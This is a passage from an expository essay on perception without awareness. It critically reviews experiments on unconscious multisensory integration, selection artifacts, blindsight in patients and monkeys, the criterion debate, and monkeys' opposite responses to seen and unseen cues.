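Those participants heard the beep clearly. In 2012, Palmer and Ramsey studied the opposite direction, the influence of a hidden sight on a heard sound. They used the McGurk effect, in which people who watch lips forming "ga" while a voice says "ba" usually hear "da". When Palmer and Ramsey suppressed the lips from awareness, the effect vanished. But in other experiments in the same study, the match between the hidden lip movements and the speech people heard still influenced where they directed their attention. Palmer and Ramsey concluded that cross-modal effects can occur without consciousness, but that a person has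 to be conscious of the influencing signal.

That rule seems too strong, because Delong and Noppeney found that invisible pictures shifted where people heard sounds. It might still be true that visual input people aren't aware of can change where they hear a sound but not which syllable they hear.

Even the narrower version may have little to do with consciousness. Flash suppression is thought to weaken the visual signal as early as the primary visual cortex, so the lips might fail to affect hearing because their signal is too weak when it reaches the areas that process speech. To show that the missing experience is responsible, an experimenter would need to compare the hidden lips with lips that people see but that produce an equally weak signal. This is hard to arrange, and the same problem affects any argument that consciousness is necessary for an effect because the effect is absent without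 it.

### Digits that people neither saw nor heard

All these experiments leave one signal plainly visible or audible. Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014) set out to hide both signals in *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*.

On each trial, a participant received a written digit and a spoken digit, which were either the same (a written 8 and the word "eight") or different (a written 8 and the word "six"). Then came a written letter and a spoken letter, both easy to perceive, and the participant pressed a key as fast as possible to say whether the letters matched. If the brain had compared the digits, the result might carry over, making the participant quicker to answer "same" for the letters after matching digits and "different" after mismatched ones. Processing each digit separately could not produce this effect, because neither digit is the same or different on its own.

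The written digit appeared for 30 milliseconds between two masks. The spoken digit was about 20 decibels quieter than in the practice trials and came between bursts of scrambled speech. Before the hidden trials, participants did 96 practice trials in which they could see and hear the digits, and the carry-over in those was large, at roughly 300 milliseconds.

The effect was much smaller with hidden digits. The table shows how much faster participants were on average when the relation between the digits agreed with the relation between the letters. A minus sign means they were slower. The last column shows the percentage of correct answers when participants judged whether the digits themselves had matched, where guessing would give 50%.

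| Hidden from participants | People analysed | Gain when letters matched | Gain when letters differed | Correct about digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written digit only | 17 | 47 ms | −17 ms | 53.3% |
| Spoken digit only | 22 | −11 ms | 37 ms | 51.6% |
| Both digits | 21 | 59 ms | −32 ms | 47.2% |
| Both digits, without practice | 22 | 25 ms | 4 ms | 50.0% |

Only the gains of 47, 37 and 59 milliseconds were statistically significant, each by a narrow margin (p = 0.04, 0.035 and 0.04). With both digits hidden, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0 to 118 milliseconds.

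The pattern is also odd. In the practice trials, agreement sped up both kinds of answer. With both digits hidden, it sped up "same" answers but, if anything, slowed "different" ones. More simply, matching digits made people about 45 milliseconds faster whatever the letters were (59 milliseconds for matching letters and 32 for different ones). This is not what Faivre and colleagues had predicted, but it would still be integration if it is real, because the brain has to compare the digits to tell whether they match. When only the spoken digit was hidden, however, matching digits made people about 24 milliseconds slower. Faivre and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the reversal, including the sudden drop in loudness after the practice trials, and leave the question to later experiments.

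The effect did not appear in a further group of 22 people who went straight to the hidden digits. They did 192 hidden trials and never consciously saw or heard the digits. Faivre and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results favoured no effect over an effect of up to 59 milliseconds by a factor of between four and five. They infer that people need conscious practice before they can integrate such digits unconsciously. Practice might strengthen the processing of each digit separately, or set up the comparison, which could then run without awareness.

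This inference requires comparing the groups with and without practice. For matching letters, the gain was 59 milliseconds with practice and 25 without. The 34-millisecond difference is only about one standard error, judging by the confidence intervals, so the experiments don't show very clearly that practice matters, even if the effect in the practised group was real.

### Whether both digits were really hidden

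The percentages in the last column of the table are the main evidence that participants were unaware of the digits. Participants might have noticed the digits but forgotten them while answering the question about the letters, so Faivre and colleagues tested new participants, who ignored the letters and judged the digits immediately. The new participants did no better than chance.

A more serious worry is that a participant who clearly heard "eight" but didn't see the written digit would still have to guess whether the two matched. Faivre and colleagues reply that the experiments with only one masked digit had already shown that both kinds of masking worked. Anyone who perceived the masked digit in those experiments could have compared it with the unmasked one and answered correctly, but participants scored close to chance.

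But the participants scored close to chance only after the researchers removed everyone who scored above 65 per cent. They removed 9 of the 26 people with a hidden written digit and 6 of the 28 with a hidden spoken one. Luck doesn't explain these high scores, because guessing over 96 trials gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and fewer than one guesser in 500 would score above 65 per cent. So the visual masking failed for about a third of the participants, and the auditory masking for about a fifth.

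If the masks failed equally often, and independently, when both digits were hidden, about half of those participants would have perceived at least one digit. Only about 7 per cent, or one or two of the 21, would have perceived both. The same-or-different question could have exposed only those one or two, so it is unsurprising that nobody was removed from this experiment.

"About half" may be too high. A perceptible digit may help people notice a hidden one, much as the beep helped people see the flash, and this help was missing when both digits were hidden. The participants also said at the end of the session that they hadn't perceived any of the digits. Still, a general question after 96 trials is a weak test, and these checks aren't enough to support the description "complete unawareness".

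The score of 47.2 per cent is significantly below chance (p = 0.035), which is presumably a fluke. The main result from the same participants has a similar p-value, 0.04, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss only the first as noise without some further reason.

### Learning links between hidden names and professions

Scott and colleagues reported in 2018 that people can form a new association between two hidden signals. This would be more impressive than comparing digits whose names everyone already knows. In one experiment, participants were exposed to men's names as very quiet speech, each paired with a hidden written profession. One name went with a creative profession and another with an uncreative one. Later, just after one of the names was played, the participants saw one of the professions clearly and classified it as creative or not. They responded more slowly when the name and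 profession had been paired earlier. Ordinary priming would have made them faster, but the pairing could only affect their speed if something had linked the name to the profession. A further experiment gave a similar result with stimuli that weren't words.

Birch objects that the participants may have heard the sound without recognising the name. When people talk in the next room, you can hear a voice, and perhaps its rhythm and pitch, without making out a word. If asked which name was spoken, you would score at chance. Yet two such murmurs could sound different enough for you to associate each with a different profession, and then at least one half of each pair would have been conscious. To answer Birch, experimenters would need to show that people couldn't tell whether there was any sound, or couldn't tell one murmur from another.

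Birch's objection applies equally well to the quiet digits of Faivre and colleagues. It doesn't show that either set of participants heard anything.

Arzi and colleagues (2012) reported cross-modal learning during sleep. They played tones to sleepers while releasing odours, and the sleepers learned which tone went with which odour. Faivre and colleagues point out that the sleepers might have experienced the tones and smells at the time and forgotten them by morning.

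### Hidden speech, and a faint touch on the foot

Ching and colleagues tested the McGurk effect again in 2019, this time hiding both the voice and the lips. They paired a hidden spoken "pa" with hidden lips forming "ka", a combination that people who perceive it tend to hear as "ta". If the brain had fused the hidden signals, people should have been quicker to identify a clear "ta" afterwards. Instead, they were quicker only to identify a clear "pa", and only when the hidden lips formed a syllable that could have fused with it. So the lips affected how the brain processed the hidden sound without changing it into another sound. Ching and colleagues call this interaction rather than integration, and suspect that the earlier experiments may also have found only interaction.

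It would count as integration in the loose sense that two signals jointly produce one response, but not in the stricter sense of merging them into a new estimate.

Frumento and Preatoni (2024), in *Unconscious multisensory integration*, tested the stricter sense directly, using sight and touch. Participants in virtual-reality headsets saw a circle appear on the image of their right foot, felt a weak electric pulse on the real foot, or received both. The researchers measured each person's threshold for noticing each signal, then set the signals 15 per cent above or below it. In one session, eight people judged which of two successive stimuli was more intense.

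When people could perceive the stimuli, the inverse-variance rule worked well. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 3 units with either sight or touch alone. The rule predicts 2.1 units with both, and the measured value was 1.86. The rule failed for stimuli below threshold, where the model barely fitted the data and the detectable differences for sight, touch and both together were statistically indistinguishable.

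The remaining evidence is the percentage of correct guesses. With both hidden signals, participants chose the more intense stimulus 55 per cent of the time, which was just significantly better than chance (p = 0.04). With one hidden signal, they didn't do significantly better than chance. Frumento and Preatoni take this as a sign of integration. But the scores for one signal and for two did not differ significantly (p = 0.67), and this is the comparison that matters. One score can be significantly better than chance and another not, even when the difference between them is small.

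Even a clear advantage for two signals would not have been enough to show integration. A person who uses the circle on some trials and the pulse on others, depending on which gets through, can do better with both available than with either alone. The same problem arose with the cell that follows the stronger signal.

Twelve people also had their brain activity recorded with electrodes on the scalp. A standard analysis found no sign of integration. The researchers then separated the recordings into four components. In one, the response to both hidden signals together differed from the response to either alone between about 190 and 260 milliseconds after the stimulus. Frumento and Preatoni describe their evidence as preliminary, which seems fair.

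They knew of only three earlier experiments that hid both signals from people who were awake: one used digits, one used names and professions, and one used syllables. As of late 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of any of the three, and no meta-analysis of them. Pooling their results wouldn't help much, because the experiments used different tasks and different criteria for success.

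### How selecting "unaware" people creates an effect

Excluding everyone who passes the awareness test still leaves some people who were aware but failed it by chance. Their results can make an effect look unconscious, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 see nothing and guess, so they get 50 per cent of the answers right in the long run. The other 50 catch glimpses and get 60 per cent right in the long run. Only those who catch glimpses show priming, which speeds up their responses by 100 milliseconds.

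An experimenter gives everyone an awareness test of 100 trials and keeps those who get 55 or fewer right. About 43 of the 50 guessers and about 9 of the 50 people who catch glimpses remain. These 52 people score 49 per cent on average, as if none of them had seen anything. The 9 who caught glimpses show an average priming effect of 100 milliseconds and the guessers show none, so the group's average is 9 × 100/52, or about 17 milliseconds. The experimenter mistakenly reports this as priming without awareness.

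If the nine took the test again, they would score about 60 per cent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People selected for low scores on a noisy test are, on average, better at it than their scores suggest. A longer test reduces this error. With 400 trials and the same cut-off of 55 per cent, only about one of the fifty would be wrongly selected.

This problem affects the experiments in which Faivre and colleagues hid one digit, because those are the ones from which they excluded participants. It doesn't explain the result with both digits hidden, but there the question about the digits could miss someone who perceived one of them.

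Faivre and colleagues also used a method that requires no selection. They plotted each person's priming effect against their score on the digits and found no relation. But the scores barely measured stable differences between people. With both digits hidden, their standard deviation was between 5 and 6 points, when guessing alone would give about 5. Nearly all the variation was luck, which would not correlate with priming. Noise of this kind flattens the line fitted to the plot, so the line can predict priming at zero awareness even when all the priming depends on awareness.

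Experimenters can make the same mistake with trials as with people. In the scalp recordings, Frumento and Preatoni discarded the trials on which participants reported a supposedly hidden stimulus. This removed 22 per cent of the trials with weak circles and 23 per cent of those with weak circles and pulses, although participants had missed at least 90 per cent of such stimuli in the check beforehand. If participants noticed about a fifth of the stimuli well enough to report them, they probably had a faint impression of some others that they did not report.

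### Place and timing, or meaning

The evidence for integration without awareness is strongest for place and timing. Cells in an anaesthetised cat's colliculus combine a light with a sound from the same direction. In awake people, a picture they rate as invisible can shift where they hear a sound, and a beep from the same side as a suppressed flash seems to help the flash become visible. People were conscious of the sound in both experiments, so the results support integration when a person is unaware of one signal, but not when they are unaware of both.

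The evidence is much weaker for meaning and speech. The McGurk effect disappears when people don't see the lips, and hidden syllables influence each other without fusing. People may be able to match a written 8 to the word "eight" without awareness of either, but the only support is one barely significant result in 21 people, some of whom may well have perceived one of the digits. It is also unsettled whether people can learn a *new* link between two signals they don't experience. The reported link between names and professions appeared in more than one experiment, which counts in its favour, but Birch's murmur could explain it.

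Global workspace theory can accommodate the colliculus because, as Faivre and colleagues note, it allows local cells to combine senses without broadcast. It is harder to explain how such cells could compare or associate meanings. An experiment could settle the matter by testing, over several hundred trials, whether each participant can detect each signal alone, then presenting both signals at the same strength to everyone and excluding nobody afterwards.

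## Blindsight: acting on what one reports not seeing

To hide a picture from a healthy person, an experimenter has to flash it briefly, mask it or drown it out. Some people with damage at the back of the brain say they see nothing even when shown a bright, unobscured light, but they often point to it if persuaded to guess where it is.

These people have lost some or all of the primary visual cortex, or V1. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* explains that V1 contains a map of the visual field, so losing part of it blinds a person in the matching part of the field. The left V1 serves the right half of what both eyes see, and the right V1 serves the left half. Losing V1 on one side therefore removes half the view through each eye, a condition called hemianopia.

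William James wrote in 1890 that people who lose this region (V1) on both sides are totally blind. Later anatomy made that puzzling, because the eyes also send signals elsewhere in the brain. Weiskrantz (2010), in *Looking back*, lists several routes that bypass V1. One runs to the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure whose cells combined light and sound in the anaesthetised cats. This route is larger than the auditory nerve. Another runs to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. The thalamic relay that supplies V1 also sends some fibres straight to other visual areas of the cortex.

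These routes seem to matter. *Implicit Selective Attention* reports that in monkeys without V1, destroying the colliculus or temporarily blocking its link to the pulvinar impairs their remaining vision. Small surviving parts of V1 could explain some human cases, but not all, because *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* describes blindsight in people who have had a hemispherectomy, an operation that removes or disconnects half of the cortex.

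### Making people guess

Monkeys without V1 were clearly not blind. One of them, Helen, learned to find her way through an obstacle course, although she couldn't recognise faces or food. Experimenters can't ask a monkey what it sees, so they offer it a choice between answers and reward the correct one. Doctors mostly asked patients with V1 damage what they saw, and the patients said they saw nothing.

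In the early 1970s a patient called DB had an operation that removed his right V1 along with a benign tumour. His eye surgeon noticed that DB could find an outstretched hand on his blind side better than he should have been able to. Weiskrantz and the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington then tested DB the way one tests a monkey, by showing a pattern in the blind half of his view and making him choose between two answers, such as "X" and "O", even if he felt he was only guessing. DB did well on many such tasks, which surprised both him and the experimenters.

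The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left V1 after a road accident at the age of eight. In an experiment that Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz published in 1997, a small black disc flashed during one of two short intervals and GY had to say which. When they told him in advance where the disc would appear, he was right on 98 per cent of trials at one location but reported awareness on only 65 per cent. Even if all his errors came on the trials where he reported no awareness, he got 33 of every 35 of those right, compared with the 17 or 18 expected from guessing.

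Not everyone with this damage shows blindsight, and most of what we know about it comes from a few unusual people. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* reports a group of patients who did no better than chance at detecting a stimulus or judging emotion, gender or shape.

### TN in the corridor

DB and GY could each rely on one intact half of the visual field in daily life. TN had no intact half, because two strokes had destroyed V1 on one side and then the other. De Gelder and colleagues described him in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008). They found no working visual cortex when they scanned his brain.

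The researchers cluttered a long corridor with obstacles. According to Hanover College's account, they told TN that it was empty and that he wouldn't need his cane, and he reluctantly agreed to walk down it. A researcher followed in case he stumbled. TN stepped around a box, avoided a tripod and reached the far end.

So TN had spatial awareness in the functional sense while describing himself as blind. But a filmed walk is weaker evidence than hundreds of scored trials. CORDIS's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* adds that TN might conceivably have listened for echoes, although this is very unlikely because the corridor was silent. It also says that nobody knows which pathway guided him.

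### A monkey's way of answering "nothing there"

A patient with blindsight can deny seeing a light he has just located. Weiskrantz recorded such reports systematically using what he called commentary keys. *A little history goes a long way* describes how patients pressed these keys after every forced choice to indicate whether they had seen the stimulus. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig gave monkeys something similar to press.

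*Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the procedure used with monkeys that had lost V1 on one side. A monkey began each trial by touching a square in the middle of a screen. A light then flashed briefly in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching where it had flashed. The monkeys were right more than 90 per cent of the time, even in the affected half of the visual field.

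In the next task, some trials had no flash, and on those the monkeys earned a reward by touching a large white square that stayed on the screen on their good side. On the other trials, they earned it by touching the light. They touched the lights that flashed on their good side. But when a light flashed on the affected side, they touched the white square, although they had located such lights easily in the earlier task.

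Touching the white square can stand in for a report because it classifies the trial. A monkey can reach for a light simply because a signal about the light's position steers its hand there. But the square is always in the same place, and the monkey has learned to touch it when nothing appears. A monkey that touches the square after a flash is treating the flash as nothing, much as GY does when he presses the "not seen" key. In a follow-up, *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (1997), Cowey and Stoerig also trained monkeys to respond differently to one light and to two. When one of a pair fell on the affected side, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if there had been only one light.

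The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected that the two 1995 tasks differ in more than the answers available to the monkeys. A monkey has more to remember when it must touch any flash, or touch the square if there is none. In people, a heavier memory load can narrow attention, so perhaps the monkeys consciously saw the lights in the easy task and overlooked them in the hard one. Allen-Hermanson accepts that the original design can't exclude this, but doubts that damage to V1 would cause a memory problem. He also points out that the blindsight interpretation leaves it unclear why unconscious vision would guide a monkey's hand in one task but not in another where touching the light is still rewarded.

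Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, repeated the comparison using the same lights for both tasks and running both in the same session. Two monkeys, each without its left V1, answered by moving their eyes. In the forced-choice task, a spot always appeared in one of two places, and the monkey earned juice by looking at it. In the yes/no task, no spot appeared on 70 per cent of trials, and on those the monkey earned juice by keeping its eyes still.

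Suppose that a monkey either finds the spot or guesses between the two places. If it finds the spot on 80 per cent of trials and guesses on the other 20, it will score 80 + 10 = 90 per cent. A monkey with a forced-choice score of P therefore finds the spot on 2P − 1 of the trials, so it should look at the spot about that often in the yes/no task. Yoshida and Isa also tested the monkeys' good side with a spot so dim that they sometimes missed it.

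| Monkey and side | Forced choice, correct | Yes/no, predicted | Yes/no, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, affected side | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, affected side | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, good side, dim spot | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, good side, dim spot | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The prediction holds for dim spots on the good side but fails badly on the affected side, so poor vision alone doesn't explain the gap. The find-or-guess model is crude, but a more careful analysis, for which Yoshida and Isa varied the proportion of blank trials, gave the same result. It also showed that the monkeys leaned towards "yes" on the affected side when half of the trials had a spot, so they weren't missing spots because they were reluctant to say yes.

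Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, point out that a sceptic can regard the monkey's yes/no answer in experiments of this kind as one more behaviour guided by unconscious information. We read the answer as a report because people with similar damage say "I saw nothing", but this assumes that the monkey had visual experiences to lose. Crump and Birch therefore think the experiments bear more directly on whether monkeys' conscious vision, if they have it, depends on the same parts of the brain as ours.

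### Abilities that seem to be missing

If blindsight is vision without experience, the things it can't do might indicate what experience is for. *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* (Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka, 2026) lists flexible behaviour, context-dependent integration, binding across the senses, perceptual constancy and generalisation to new situations, and proposes looking for them in bees. The evidence is much better for some items than for others.

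DB could tell an X from an O, but he might have used the directions of the lines without putting them together, because an X contains only slanting lines and an O contains lines in every direction. Efron shapes, which are rectangles with the same area but different proportions, test whether a person can perceive shape. For example, a 4 by 4 cm square and a 5 by 3.2 cm rectangle both have an area of 16 square centimetres and are made of two horizontal and two vertical lines, so a person has to perceive how the lines are arranged to tell them apart. A 16 by 1 cm rectangle would be too easy to tell from the square, because about 94 per cent of its outline runs in one direction.

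In the test, DB couldn't tell squares from moderately elongated rectangles, or a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. Weiskrantz eventually concluded that DB could not perceive form. But *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) reports that some aspects of shape perception survive much better in blindsight generally than people had thought.

Constancy is the ability to perceive a thing as unchanged when the signal from it changes. A white shirt, for example, still looks white when its wearer walks from daylight into yellow lamplight. DB remained sensitive to the wavelength of light but had lost even simple forms of colour constancy. GY could distinguish a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but he lost this ability when the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly. With red and blue patches, his score fell from 92 to 48 per cent if he kept his eyes closed until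 the patch had appeared. He seems to have relied on how strongly a sudden change caught his attention. Shape constancy, as when a tilted plate still looks round, is harder to assess, because a person who can't combine lines into a shape doesn't perceive a shape that could stay constant.

Persaud and Cowey asked GY to choose the part of his blind field where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. With a high-contrast pattern, 62 per cent of his choices were the place where it had appeared, almost as many as when they asked him to choose that place (64 per cent). He had the information but apparently couldn't use it flexibly enough to choose a different place. Other researchers stress that patients rarely act on things in the blind field unless someone prompts them.

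Monkeys with blindsight can behave flexibly. ASHBi (2021), a research institute at Kyoto University, describes an experiment in which monkeys searched a blank screen for a hidden area. When a monkey's gaze entered the area, a visual signal appeared, and juice followed two seconds later. The monkeys learned to find the area even when the signal appeared on their affected side. ASHBi's summary of a review of this research adds that such monkeys keep their short-term spatial memory, can direct their attention deliberately and can learn associations.

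Tamietto and colleagues describe no experiment showing that binding across the senses is missing in people with blindsight. The claim is plausible for recognising by sight an object learned by touch, which requires perceiving its shape. It is less plausible for simpler kinds of integration, because the colliculus combines lights and sounds from the same place and still receives signals from the eyes after V1 is lost. Their argument about generalisation also rests partly on a prediction. Bees can learn to choose by the number of items in a display even when the items' colour, shape and arrangement change. Tamietto and colleagues expect people with blindsight to fail at this, but nobody has tested it.

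Even when it is well established that patients with blindsight fail at a task, the failure may have nothing to do with their lack of visual experience. Destroying V1 removes most of the visual signal, in addition to any effect it has on consciousness. Sensitivity to contrast in blindsight is about a hundredth of normal, so a patient may fail because the signal is too weak, as a person with normal vision would in thick fog.

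### Poor sight and a cautious "no"

Some researchers think the patients do see, but very badly, and don't call it seeing. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) gives the fullest defence of this view. The argument relies on the criterion problem, which also affects masking experiments. Whether a person says "yes, I saw it" depends on how much evidence they require (their response criterion) as well as on their sensitivity.

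Suppose that on each trial the visual system produces a number representing the evidence for a light. The number averages 0 on blank trials and 2 when there is a light, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so the sensitivity, d′, is 2. Someone who says yes whenever the number exceeds 1, halfway between the averages, will report a light on 84 per cent of the trials with one and 16 per cent of the blank trials. Someone with the same sensitivity who says yes only when the number exceeds 3 will report just 16 per cent of the lights, with almost no false reports on blank trials, and will look nearly blind.

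In a forced-choice test, a light appears in one of two intervals, and the cautious person has to say which. They only have to pick the interval with the larger number, so their criterion no longer matters, and with the same sensitivity they will be right about 92 per cent of the time. The same faint signal can therefore make a person seem nearly blind on one test and have excellent vision on the other, without any unconscious perception.

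GY was about this cautious. Azzopardi and Cowey measured how far his criterion was from the halfway point, in standard deviations. It was about 2 when he had to say whether a light was present, as in the example, and about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals. For moving stimuli, his sensitivities in the two kinds of test were perfectly correlated, and his cautious criterion seemed to explain why he performed differently in them.

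Phillips predicts that if patients are merely cautious, their answers should depend on how they are asked. Stoerig and Barth asked GY to press a button when he *saw* something, and he hardly ever pressed it for lights in his blind field. When they asked him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of that field. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues studied a patient, GR, who appeared to have ordinary blindsight when she could answer only yes or no. But when she used the four-step scale, her above-chance performance seemed to come with vague experiences. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998) reports that GY, too, discriminated better when he was more aware.

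Patients' descriptions help explain why someone might have an experience but hesitate to call it sight. GY compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Another patient, EY, could reach for a light but said it looked "like nothing at all".

The view also explains why GY had trouble choosing where the striped pattern was *not*. He may have picked the place with the stronger signal, as usual, and switched to the other place only when he was sure he had seen the pattern. With such a cautious criterion, he would rarely be sure and would keep making the mistake.

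Static stimuli are harder for Phillips to explain. For these, GY's sensitivity itself was higher in the forced choice than in the yes/no test, even after Azzopardi and Cowey allowed for the advantage of comparing two intervals. A cautious criterion can't produce this difference, but an unstable one can, because it lowers the sensitivity measured in the yes/no test. If the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, it adds as much variation as the signal already has, and a true sensitivity of 2 will be measured as 2/√2, or about 1.4. Phillips thinks that GY had too little useful experience of static things in his blind field to keep his criterion steady. The same instability might explain why the monkeys missed spots, which caution can't explain.

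### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast or high-contrast ones. They base their argument on faint, static or slow-moving stimuli. In one experiment, researchers weakened the stimuli on the patient GY's good side until he discriminated them no better than those on his blind side. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, so Michel and Lau think he wasn't generally timid. But his bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well on the blind side.

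Phillips had anticipated part of this, arguing that one person can know a traffic light is red by its colour while a colour-blind person knows it by its position. Equal scores don't show that things look the same to both, and GY might reasonably apply a stricter standard to something that hardly looks visual. Michel and Lau reply that small changes in contrast, speed or position *within* the blind field also change how often GY reports awareness, without a matching change in performance. They find it hard to believe that he adopts a new standard each time, since people with normal sight are bad at keeping different standards for different places.

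They also argue that a shift in criterion can reflect a change in what a person perceives, not only in how they answer. A ventriloquist's puppet changes where a voice seems to come from, and such illusions can appear in the statistics as a change of criterion. The brain may have a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which a person experiences nothing. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet we don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. If damage to V1 leaves most signals below that level, GY's "no" is accurate. His answers to static lights might then be unstable because he has no experience of them to guide him.

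The two explanations make the same predictions about hits, false alarms and forced choices, so we can't choose between them from these figures alone. Phillips prefers his because it needs only one criterion. This seems a fairly weak reason when Michel and Lau have independent evidence for the other kind of explanation.

A vague awareness of "something" could sometimes explain how patients discriminate between particular features, so Michel and Lau's argument that it can't is less convincing. GY said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green, and that difference is enough to choose between them. It is much harder to see how he could use the strength of a feeling to judge which way a pattern was moving.

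Later work has complicated the dispute without settling it. In 2015 Yoshida and Isa suggested that their monkeys might have had no awareness at all of the static spots. According to ASHBi, the Kyoto review in 2021 instead likened such monkeys to patients with type 2 blindsight, who feel that something is there but don't see it. (Type 1 patients report no awareness of any kind.) *On the bright side of blindsight* (2025) describes observations that fit neither type. Tamietto and colleagues, writing in 2026, treat the patients as lacking conscious vision and don't discuss Phillips's objection. The objection matters for their proposal. If Phillips is right, their list of missing abilities describes very poor *conscious* vision, and a bee that has those abilities would show only that it sees better than GY does.

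### Animals that never had a V1

Whoever is right about the criterion, a person can use vision to locate a light or avoid a tripod and sincerely deny seeing it. Spatial guidance can occur without *reported* experience, so avoiding an obstacle is, by itself, poor evidence that an animal experiences it.

Allen-Hermanson raises the possibility that some animals are "naturally blindsighted", meaning that all their sensing happens without conscious experience. Frogs and fish, for example, rely heavily on the tectum, their counterpart of our colliculus. If the colliculus can guide TN down a corridor without any experience that he can report, perhaps the tectum guides a frog in the same way.

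But TN's brain developed with a V1 and then lost it, and what the remaining pathways, including the colliculus, can do depends on that history. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys could barely locate lights just after surgery and took about eight weeks to exceed 90 per cent, and ASHBi reports drastic changes in their visual circuits as they recovered. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* notes that monkeys who lost V1 on one side at two months old could see more as adults than monkeys who lost it in adulthood. If the age at which V1 is lost makes that much difference, it is risky to infer what the tectum does in a frog, whose vision never depended on V1, from what the colliculus does in a man after two strokes. This also weakens blindsight as an objection to the midbrain theory of experience.

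As with Huxley's man with the injured spinal cord, TN's denial shows at most that no visual experience reaches the parts of his brain that control speech.

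## Monkeys' opposite responses to seen and unseen cues

The monkeys that touched a white square after a flash were brain-damaged. Testing whether a healthy animal perceives some things consciously and others unconsciously requires a task in which the two kinds of perception lead to different, preferably opposite, behaviour.

Psychologists already had such tasks for people. In an example from Crump and Birch's *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, people are exposed to the word SPICE and then have to complete the stem SPI… with a different word. If SPICE was clearly visible, they tend to write a word such as SPIKE. If it flashed by too quickly for them to see, they tend to write SPICE, despite the instruction. Psychologists call this kind of opposition a double dissociation.

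### A star on the wrong side

Monkeys can't complete words, but they can choose between left and right. *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* (2021) reports seven experiments that use this choice. The researchers tested 145 adults and four rhesus macaques, first establishing the pattern of opposite responses in people and then looking for it in the monkeys.

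One of the tasks in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) was a guessing game, which 36 people played first. Two treasure chests appeared on a screen. A star marked one chest, and the reward was always in the other. The star was easy to see on some trials, but on others a mask replaced it after 17 or 33 milliseconds, and people who didn't know about the star said they had seen nothing.

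People soon learned to choose the other chest when they could see the star, but they did significantly worse than chance (p = 0.021) when they couldn't, because the star drew them to the wrong chest.

The monkeys did the same. They learned the rule when the star was easy to see, but with the hidden star they chose correctly on only 43.5 per cent of trials and didn't improve over hundreds of attempts. The hidden star had only a weak effect. Following it was always wrong, so if a monkey followed it on a fraction q of trials and guessed on the rest, it would be right on (1 − q)/2 of them. A score of 43.5 per cent would then mean that q was about 13 per cent. Guessing alone would produce such a result only about once in 5,500 times, so it was unlikely to be luck.

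The second task measured how quickly monkeys and people looked at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before the target, a star appeared on the opposite side for either 250 milliseconds or 17 to 33 milliseconds. In comparison trials, a star appeared on each side, giving no clue to where the target would be. Compared with those trials, both species were faster after a single star shown for 250 milliseconds and slower after a single star shown for 17 to 33 milliseconds.

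### Why a score below chance is informative

If the monkeys had scored 90 per cent with the long star and 50 per cent with the brief one, we couldn't tell whether they had processed the brief star unconsciously but couldn't use it, or whether the mask had wiped out the signal before it got far beyond the eye. A score reliably below 50 per cent rules out the second explanation, because a monkey can't keep choosing the wrong chest unless its brain has registered where the star was.

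The result also rules out a single process that works better when the star is stronger. The score would be 50 per cent with no star, and such a process would raise it steadily as the star lasted longer, but the real score fell below 50 before it rose. *Measuring unconscious cognition* states the more general principle that if two measures of visual information move in opposite directions, a single source of information can't be driving both.

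Opposite effects also have a practical advantage. An experiment like the one with hidden digits is convincing only if the participants were completely unaware of the digits. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* that a double dissociation doesn't require complete unawareness. For example, if someone knows the rule and faintly sees the star, the glimpse should *raise* their score, so it can't explain a score below chance.

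A player who doesn't know the rule and glimpses a flicker on the left may well take it as a hint that the target is there. To address this, Ben-Haim's group ran a version in which they told people from the start that the target would be opposite the cue. According to Crump and Birch, these people still did better than chance when they reported seeing the cue and worse than chance when they reported not seeing it. Researchers can't run this version with monkeys, because they can't explain the rule to them.

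Hampton (2021), in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, objects to the name "double dissociation". Hampton reserves the term for cases where two manipulations have complementary effects on two different outcomes, whereas Ben-Haim and colleagues varied only how long the cue lasted, within a single kind of task. This objection is mostly about terminology. The results show that the star cue influences behaviour in two ways, but they leave open whether either is conscious.

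### Two unconscious processes

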